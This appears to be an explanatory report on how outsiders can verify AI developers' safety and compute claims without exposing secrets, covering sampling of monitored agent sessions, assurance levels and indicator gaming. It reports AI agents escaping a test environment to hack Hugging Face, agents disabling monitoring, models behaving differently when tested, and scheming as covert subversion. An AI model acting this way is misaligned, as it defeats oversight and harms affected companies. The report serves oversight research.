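# Verifying AI developers' safety and compute-use disclosures without revealing sensitive details

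## What developers disclose, what they keep secret, and what verification adds

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish statements about how they keep those systems safe and how much computing power ("compute") they use. Such a statement, whether made to the public or to a regulator, is a disclosure. Outsiders can rarely check disclosures because the evidence is in the company's servers, its staff's messages and the AI model itself, and the company has reasons, some better than others, to keep it private. Verification means checking whether a disclosure is true using evidence beyond the developer's own word. The difficulty is doing this without making the developer reveal everything.

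A large AI model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a company with millions of users runs inference continuously. The unit of computation for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

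### The main kinds of disclosure

Most of what developers publish about safety and compute takes one of five forms:

- Safety frameworks set out in advance which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.
- Model reports, which the industry often calls system cards, come out with a new model and give test results. Details of how the company reached those results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.
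- Risk reports argue from the evidence to a conclusion about how likely some serious harm is.
- Incident reports describe a failure after it has happened. OpenAI published one about July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Compute figures state how much computation went into a training run, or how much a company used over some period.

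Anthropic made a typical safety claim in its February 2026 Risk Report when it argued that there is a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed that argument.

Claims about compute are often less precise. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR would study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. "Largest" is a claim about compute, since it is true only if no other such run at OpenAI used more. To confirm it, an outsider would need a list of the runs, the FLOP each one used, and reason to believe the list is complete.

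Companies still do much of the testing behind these documents themselves, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Readers of a model report therefore usually rely on the developer for both the test and the account of it.

### What they keep secret, and how good the reasons are

The table sorts the evidence by the harm that releasing it would do. The last row covers information that companies withhold even though its release could hurt only them.

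| Information | Harm if it gets out | What could usually come out safely |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft: whoever has the file has the model, and can remove its safeguards | Test scores; a short fingerprint of the file |
| Training methods, design of computing clusters | Competitors copy them | Totals and dates, at a suitable level of rounding |
| User data | Loss of privacy | Counts and rates over many users |
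| Unpatched weaknesses, details of dangerous capabilities | Misuse by criminals or hostile states | Whether a result crossed a threshold; the weakness itself, once repaired |
| Failed tests, number of incidents, terms given to assessors | Embarrassment, lost sales, lawsuits | Nearly all of it |

Developers have the strongest case for guarding weights, because nobody can call back a copied file. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the capital that weights represent and their potential for harmful use. Some outside assessors get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case of a developer handing over an unprotected copy of frontier weights just so an assessor could keep its test questions private.

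Developers keep training methods secret mainly for commercial reasons. Harack writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, and that states fear exposing vulnerabilities in industrial or military systems. These fears justify hiding a training recipe, but they are a much weaker reason to hide a rounded compute total, unless a rival could use it to work out the recipe.

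Chatbot users' data has already been exposed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes how shared ChatGPT conversations and hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations became publicly searchable, and how data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information. Verification can add to this exposure when an assessor reads conversation logs to confirm that a safeguard works.

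Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy with the clearest time limit, at least for software flaws. OpenAI said that its agents got into Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing the details of such a flaw before it is fixed would let other attackers use it, but most of that risk is gone after the fix. The risk of publishing knowledge about weapons does not expire in the same way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of how their models might be used for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and expect non-public information to matter more as systems grow more capable.

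Assessors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in the training data, deliberately or accidentally, and the next score means little. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may also contain some of that knowledge.

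To tell whether a company is keeping something secret to protect its reputation, it helps to ask who could do harm with the information, and whether the harm would come from showing it to an assessor bound by confidentiality or only from publishing it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, and that it got four. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, 20 are often necessary, NPR reported. Nobody could use those numbers to steal a model or build a weapon, so a company that wanted them hidden would be protecting its reputation.

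Withholding is harder to judge when one broad reason covers both kinds of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lets OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each of these can be a real obstacle to disclosure, but is also broad enough to be used to withhold a document that is only embarrassing. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the company answered his subpoena with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegation. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing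 a state investigator than for refusing the public, because the investigator is not a competitor, although papers filed in a lawsuit can eventually reach competitors.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) anticipated this in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They accepted that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, but warned that these concerns can become an incentive to evade scrutiny. They proposed giving outside auditors privileged and secured access. Companies already give similar access to financial auditors and potential buyers.

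### Verifiable claims, from 2020 to 2026

The idea of verifiable claims in AI comes from the same 2020 report, which several dozen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes wrote after a workshop in April 2019. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether any of them kept to theirs. The report contrasts this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft mainly because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

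They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can assess using evidence and arguments. The definition does not require certainty, so a check may show only that a claim is more or less likely to be true. Formal verification in computer science, by contrast, aims for a mathematical proof.

The report recommended ten mechanisms. Four are institutional: third-party auditing, red teaming (deliberately attacking one's own system to find its flaws), bounties for reporting bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), and privacy-preserving machine learning. Three concern hardware: secure chips, compute support for academics, and "high-precision compute measurement", in which one or more labs would estimate the computing used in a single project in great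 detail. OpenAI wrote at the time that it would look to adopt several of these mechanisms.

Developers and outside groups have since tried much of the list. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now routinely use red teaming, and OpenAI's Hugging Face report is an example of incident sharing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided third-party review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at all four. This is substantial progress since 2020, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in January 2026 that even the best third-party assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

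Secure hardware took longer to reach the stage of testing a proprietary model. A first trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. In 2026, Trask and colleagues ran private test questions against a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a protected area of a processor. The design prevented the assessors from seeing the model's weights and Google from seeing the questions.

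Events in 2026 then led to public demand for outside checks. In October, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, calling its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, the Associated Press reported. Executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and several backed placing assessors inside their offices. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for editorial control and protection from interference. A promise of outside checking is itself a disclosure, and its value depends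 on what the assessors are allowed to examine.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

People use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what a result proves. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a training compute figure. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as a model's skill at hacking. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified outsider. In Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI, the auditor verifies the developer's claims and also judges its practices against a standard.

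Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Nobody can check this disputed assurance as worded, because "constant" and "oversight" have no fixed meaning. If the company instead said that an automated monitor read every action of every agent in its hacking tests during July, it would be making a claim in the strict sense, which is a single proposition with a fixed scope and period.

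To verify a developer's claim that a monitor reads every agent action, an assessor would compare the record of agent actions with the record of what the monitor read and look for gaps, which gives a yes-or-no answer. To evaluate the monitor, the assessor would stage escape attempts and measure the share it flags. An audit would include both and also check who received the alerts, whether that person could stop a test, and whether the whole arrangement meets a recognised standard.

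A claim that a monitor reads everything can be true even if the monitor flags nothing and is therefore worthless as oversight. Verifying a claim adds confidence only that its exact words are true, so the wording deserves as much care as the check.

### The trade-off between checking and secrecy

Any check short of a full audit requires choosing how narrow the question is, how deep the examination goes, and who sees which evidence. Each of these limits protects sensitive details but reduces what people can learn from the check, as the monitoring claim illustrates.

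If the assessor asks only whether the monitor was running, OpenAI can keep its detection rules secret, so attackers can't use them to work around the monitor. But the assessor then doesn't learn whether the monitor catches anything, and learns nothing about tests outside the hacking programme. If the company chooses the question, it may also choose one it is sure to pass.

Depth is how close the assessor gets to the raw evidence. A company's summary of the logs exposes no training methods or user data, but it can leave out the one session that matters. The full logs include every session but expose far more sensitive information. For some claims, even full logs of a model's behaviour would not be enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that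 it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

Examining a model's internal activity may help assessors detect deceptive answers. In one experiment, simple classifiers that read this activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experiment required access to the model's weights and internal activations, which developers guard most closely. Harack notes that assessors can generally only put questions to a model and read its replies. Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to be sufficient on their own. Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to show readers how deep an assessment went.

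The last choice is who sees the full logs. OpenAI could show them to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic did something similar with its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version, and the public got a redacted one. Under this arrangement, the public can't follow the reasoning and has to trust the reviewer. A reviewer can partly make up for this by stating whether the hidden parts mattered. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

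A company can sometimes concede more on one of these choices if it holds firm on another. If only a yes-or-no answer about the monitor leaves the room, OpenAI has less to fear from letting an assessor read the raw logs inside. A narrow question can therefore allow deeper access, provided the assessor has a say in choosing the question.

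## Checking selected indicators instead of auditing everything

A full audit needs broad access to a company's records, staff and systems. A less demanding option is to check only a few facts, called indicators, chosen to represent a wider practice. An indicator can be a quantity, such as the share of AI agents' work that a monitor read, or a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the safety team had the power to stop a training run.

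Suppose a company announces that it monitored at least 95% of internal agent sessions last quarter. A session is one continuous piece of work by an AI agent inside the company, such as fixing a bug or running an experiment. Outside assessors care about this kind of claim. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that assessments should cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, such as whether its monitors cover all deployments.

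### Turning a disclosure into an indicator

The announcement sounds precise because it contains a percentage, but an assessor can't check it until six things are fixed.

| What to fix | Possible wording | Risk if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every session an agent ran on company systems, including tests and training | The company leaves out the research systems where the riskiest work happens |
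| Definition | An automated monitor read every action within ten minutes and recorded a score | A monitor that read only the first few actions counts |
| Period | Sessions that ended between 1 July and 30 September 2026 | The company picks its best weeks |
| Evidence source | Logs from the servers that run the model, compared with the monitor's log | The assessor checks the monitoring team's figures against themselves |
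| Tolerance | 95% of sessions, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim; missing records count as unmonitored | The two sides argue over near misses afterwards |
| Verdicts | Supported, contradicted, inconclusive or not assessed | The company presents an inconclusive result as a pass |

The company and the assessor should agree on all six before either looks at the data. They should choose the evidence source with particular care, because a log that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent, and agents at OpenAI were able to disable monitoring.

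If a claim is about a model, the definition also has to name the version. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify how well the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Test results for an earlier configuration don't confirm a claim about the one customers use.

An indicator can be precise without measuring what it is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of a test for whether a model could help build a biological weapon. If the questions are about pathogens, a high score may only reflect general knowledge of microbiology. The monitoring indicator has the same weakness, since it doesn't measure whether the monitor catches anything.

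### Agreed-upon procedures in accounting

Accountants already offer a service of this kind, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant agree on specific steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings from each. For example, a lender might want an accountant to compare 50 of a borrower's invoices with delivery records. The accountant would report that 48 matched and two did not, without giving an overall opinion on the borrower's accounts. The international standard for this work, ISRS 4400, distinguishes it from assurance, in which the practitioner reaches a conclusion.

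In such a report on the monitoring claim, the assessor might state that they drew 300 sessions from a list of 200,000 and found complete monitoring records for 296. They would not add that the company's oversight is adequate. This approach suits a secretive industry because the report gives the company few judgements to dispute and little material to redact.

The reader, though, has to decide what four gaps in 300 mean and whether these were the right steps to take. The company agreed to the steps and may have proposed them. A press release that mentions an "independent review" can also easily leave readers thinking the assessor approved the whole monitoring system.

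The Frontier Model Forum describes a more demanding approach that it calls confirmation. An assessor may rerun a developer's tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or examine whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. The last two require the assessor to exercise judgement, which agreed-upon procedures avoid. Rerunning a test is closer to those procedures, but it requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the developer may regard as trade secrets. Results also vary a little between runs because the models' outputs are partly random.

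### Drawing and reading the sample

To check the monitoring claim, the assessor could proceed as follows:

1. The company exports a list of every session, with an identification number, start and end times and the number of actions, but none of the content.
2. The company gives the assessor a cryptographic commitment to the list, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change.
3. The assessor uses a random number generator to pick 300 sessions.
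4. For each one, the company produces the server log and the monitor's log.
5. The assessor compares the two and counts a session as unmonitored if any action is missing from the monitor's log, or if the company can't produce the records.

The company has to finalize the list before it learns which sessions the assessor will pick, so it can't tidy up only those. The check reveals very little, because the assessor can compare times and action counts without reading what the agents wrote, and the public needs to see only the result. The total number of sessions might show competitors how heavily the company relies on agents, but the company can round it or leave it out.

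A sample of 300 sounds small for a list of 200,000. To see why it can be enough, let f be the fraction of listed sessions that went unmonitored. The chance that one random session was monitored is 1 − f, and the chance that all n sessions in a sample were monitored is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of sessions went unmonitored, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance. The total number of sessions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

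The same formula gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If an assessor finds no failures in n sessions, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. (Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) For example, if the assessor finds no failures in 300 sessions, the rate is below about 1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, the assessor would find no failures in 300 sessions no more than about one time in 20.

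The company claimed only 95% coverage, so the assessor can accept some gaps. With a sample of 300 and the tolerance set in advance, the binomial distribution gives these verdicts:

| Unmonitored sessions among the 300 | Verdict on "at least 95%" |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Supported |
| 9 to 21 | Inconclusive |
| 22 or more | Contradicted |

Fifteen gaps, exactly 5% of the sample, would not support the claim, because a company with a true failure rate of 6% could easily produce that result. Honest companies can also get an inconclusive result. A company that monitored 97% of its sessions would average nine gaps in the sample and would fail to get a "supported" result about half the time. With a sample of 1,000, the same company would get that result more than nine times in ten, so a developer confident in its figures has a reason to offer more records.

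An overall percentage can hide gaps. Suppose that 1% of the sessions are tests of the agents' hacking skills, and the company monitored none of them. The sample would contain about three such sessions, and the claim would still pass easily. The assessor should sample the hacking tests separately and report that result on its own. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who rerun tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a good way to find errors, but sessions chosen because they look suspicious can't be used to estimate the failure rate among all sessions.

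### Why an incomplete list defeats the statistics

The formula applies only to sessions on the list. Suppose the company's agents ran 200,000 sessions, but 20,000 started through an old research tool that neither the session list nor the monitor covers. The monitor read all of the other 180,000. The assessor draws 300 sessions from the list, finds no gaps and concludes that the failure rate is below 1%, when 10% of sessions went unmonitored and the company's claim is false. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the assessor could check all 180,000 listed sessions without finding a gap.

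This is a likely way for such a check to fail, even if no one lies. A tool that bypasses the company's standard software will often bypass both the session log and the monitor, so sessions missing from the log are more likely than others to be unmonitored.

To find sessions missing from the list, the assessor can start from the logs of the servers that run the model, which record requests whatever tool sent them. The assessor can draw 300 requests from these logs and trace each one back to the session list. If all 300 appear there, the rule of three puts the share of requests missing from the list below about 1%. The assessor can also add up the text that the listed agents produced and compare it with the total that the servers generated. A shortfall suggests that sessions are missing, but doesn't show what they were.

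Someone might have run a model on a server that keeps no log, and a sample drawn from the logs would miss it. To rule out unlogged runs, the assessor would need an inventory of the company's chips and an account of what they were used for. Sampling is easy, so most of the assessor's time should go into establishing that the list of runs is complete.

### Apollo Research's claim-based design

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes organising a whole assessment around claims. Assessors working inside a developer would try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. The design covers one risk, which Apollo calls scheming, where AI models covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Apollo presents the principles as a minimal starting point and borrows many of them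 from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
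- It never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
- If it reasoned about subversion, someone or something would detect it.

Apollo, the assessor, drafted the claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo published them as requirements for any developer, and OpenAI accepted nearly the same four for a pilot assessment in November. OpenAI therefore had to consent to the questions but did not simply pick ones it was sure to pass. Each claim can be verified or falsified, and the pilot adds a further outcome because Apollo's reports must include the questions it could not assess.

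Apollo Research goes further than an accountant following agreed-upon procedures, because it reaches a conclusion about each claim. This gives the reader a more useful answer, but the reader has to trust Apollo's judgement. Apollo argues that this approach can also protect secrets, because only the conclusion has to be disclosed.

Sampling helps less with these claims than with the monitoring percentage. One confirmed attempt falsifies the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but no sample can verify it. If one session in 100,000 contained an attempt, a random sample of 300 sessions would have a 0.3% chance of including one. The assessor would need to sample about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. In practice, automated monitors have to search every session, so the verdict depends on whether they can detect subversion.

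monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, take up that problem with six further claims. The first is that monitors cover all the settings in which the company uses its models internally. This is stricter than a 95% target, since a single uncovered setting would falsify it. The next two are that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Together these make it harder for a company to pass with a monitor that reads everything and flags nothing.

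### Indicators of how far AI builds AI

Several published indicators concern the automation of AI research and development. Outsiders want to know how much of this work AI already does, because automation could make progress too fast for people to oversee. The evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

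Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one such release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

An outsider would first need to know what the 26% is a percentage of. Counting tasks, working hours or money could give very different percentages, because an agent can finish hundreds of small tasks while a person makes one important decision. The outsider would also need the list of work, the definition of "led", and the exact instructions given to the rating model. Human experts could then rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

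Even a modest error rate in the ratings matters. If the rater recognised all the work that Claude led but also wrongly counted one in ten of the other tasks, it would report 26% when the true share was about 18%. But if the same rater, with the same instructions, found less than 1% in February, it can't have made that mistake often on that month's work. An assessor should therefore confirm that Anthropic used the same rater for both months, and check whether changes in how staff record their work could explain some of the rise. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack also relied on AI agents to search the records, and acknowledged that this had limitations and biases.

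OpenAI has published figures that need less interpretation. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices it charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. An assessor could recompute these figures from usage logs, price lists and staff records. But they measure how much the agents ran, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. A price change would also move the dollar figures even if the work stayed the same.

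In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. They argue that existing data, mainly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how automated real work is or show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. One metric is the capital share of research spending, which should rise if companies spend more on computers relative to staff. An assessor could check it against payroll and computing bills, which are harder to tailor to the indicator because companies already keep them for other reasons. Someone would still have to decide which costs count as research. Measuring the share of compute that goes to safety work requires a similar decision about what counts as safety.

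### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of indicator, a measure of how well its models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives results for models going back to GPT-3.5.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer takes the probability the model gave each actual next token, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over the text. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

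GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a specific milestone. He acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

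If companies are going to slow down because of a number, outsiders need to be able to reproduce it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. An assessor would need to confirm that the snapshot had not changed and that neither it nor close copies had entered the training data. They would also need to run the original models and see a list of every model OpenAI had trained, in case it had left some off the chart.

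Models are harder to compare when they divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises the concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change in how it divides text into tokens, made with GPT-4o. Suppose the new method divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as before would look worse, because its per-token figure would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect, so an assessor should ask for that figure too.

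Microsoft AI has also used the measure, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. Developers can therefore use a shared test, but a company whose training data resembles OpenAI's code will have an advantage on it, and OpenAI itself lists comparison between developers among the measure's problems.

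A bigger weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the gains from learning to reason step by step. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on the chart, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through later stages of training, and a perplexity limit would have detected almost none of that improvement.

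### Flattering choices, gaming and blind spots

Companies have a reason to offer indicators that make them look good. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that even under the recent voluntary commitments, companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. Letting the assessor choose the indicators partly solves this problem, and Apollo's four claims show that a developer will sometimes accept questions written by someone else. But an assessor can't ask about a system they have never heard of, and a company can refuse access or hire a less demanding assessor. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess.

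Once a number matters, people also find ways to improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company monitors 80,000 of 100,000 sessions, or 80%. If it splits each monitored session into five shorter ones, it can report 400,000 out of 420,000, or just over 95%, with no change in oversight. Counting actions instead of sessions would prevent this trick. A developer could get around a perplexity limit by doing less pretraining and putting more effort into later stages, or by training on less code so that its model's perplexity on a code test stayed high.

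Rotating the indicators makes gaming harder because the company doesn't know which ones will be checked. If an assessor picks five indicators at random from a list of 20 each quarter, a company that neglects one indicator has a 25% chance of having it checked that quarter and a 68% chance over a year. Surprise sampling applies a similar idea within a single indicator. The assessor chooses which dates or sessions to check after the work has happened, so the company has to keep its monitors running all the time. Both methods deter neglect only if a bad result has consequences, and neither helps when the list of sessions is incomplete.

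A model can also distort an indicator without the company's involvement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that detect when they are in a test and may change their behaviour to suit what they infer the evaluator wants. In one study, models that often did this respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what people might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models but were unreliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave. Sampling records of ordinary work avoids some of this problem, since the model was not in a staged test when it produced them.

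The most serious objection is that the important risk may be one that nobody is measuring. Better indicators can't fully answer this objection because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it is impossible to test a model in every situation and the company has to rely on proxies. Requiring the assessor to list what it did not examine at least stops readers from mistaking a narrow check for a broad one. For the monitoring claim, the list would include whether the monitor catches anything, whether anyone acts on its alerts, and which computer systems the assessor never saw. But the list can include only gaps that someone has noticed. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what capabilities the next generation of models will bring, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

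## Levels of assurance and what each one lets a verifier say

Two assessors can check the same claim and both find nothing wrong, yet one result can justify much more confidence than the other. Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use a new model before it has gone through safety testing. One assessor spends three weeks reading documents that the company selected. Another spends nine months inside the company, takes records directly from its servers and interviews staff she chooses herself. If the claim is false, the second assessor is much more likely to find out, so readers can trust her clean result more.

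Let p be the probability that the claim is false before anyone checks it, and r the probability that the check misses the problem if there is one. If true claims always pass, the probability that a claim is false even though it passed is:

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false before any check. If the three-week check would miss a false claim 60% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 13%. If the nine-month check would miss it only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%.

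Accountants call r the engagement risk. The same check can leave this risk low for mistakes but high for deception. For example, sampling from an incomplete list can catch careless errors but not items deliberately left off it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already sort their work by how much risk of this kind they accept. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, sets out two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the engagement risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still increase readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), an audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance,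 while a lighter review gives limited assurance. The risk never falls to zero at either level, according to ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants.

With reasonable assurance, the practitioner can state an opinion that the company's statement is correct in all material respects, meaning that any errors are too small to matter to readers. With limited assurance, they can state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Someone who had hardly looked could truthfully say the same, so the IAASB requires a limited assurance report to include a summary of the work and a warning that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

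Some of the other rules would also suit AI. A practitioner who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance instead. They have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. If an AI developer agreed to a thorough check and then withheld its server logs, the assessor could not relabel the work as a light check and report that nothing had come to their attention. A practitioner may also give conclusions at different levels of assurance on different parts of a subject. An AI assessor could then give reasonable assurance about a test score and limited assurance about the company's monitoring.

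A new field can start with limited assurance and move to reasonable assurance later. Most jurisdictions that are making sustainability assurance mandatory are taking this approach, according to the IAASB. A dedicated standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, while ISAE 3000 continues to cover most other subjects, which would include claims about AI safety.

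### SOC 2 reports on one date or over a period

Confidence also depends on how much time a check covers. Technology companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the company's controls over areas like security and privacy. A control, such as a lock that stops staff from running an untested model, is a procedure or technical measure that prevents or catches a problem.

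SOC 2 reports come in two types, and both give reasonable assurance. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the tests and their results. A Type 1 report therefore covers much less. Its opinion would still be correct if the company switched on a well-designed control the day before the chosen date and switched it off the day after.

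Applied to the claim about testing models before use, clean conclusions might look like this:

| Kind of check | What the practitioner could write |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance | Based on the work we did, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company's statement is materially wrong |
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects |
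| SOC 2 Type 1 | On 30 September, the company had suitably designed controls to stop staff from using untested models |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | From 1 April to 30 September, those controls were suitably designed and worked effectively |

Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers already hire accountants for SOC 2 reports, but that checks specific to AI, such as whether a company protects its model weights well enough, are far less developed.

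### The four AI Assurance Levels

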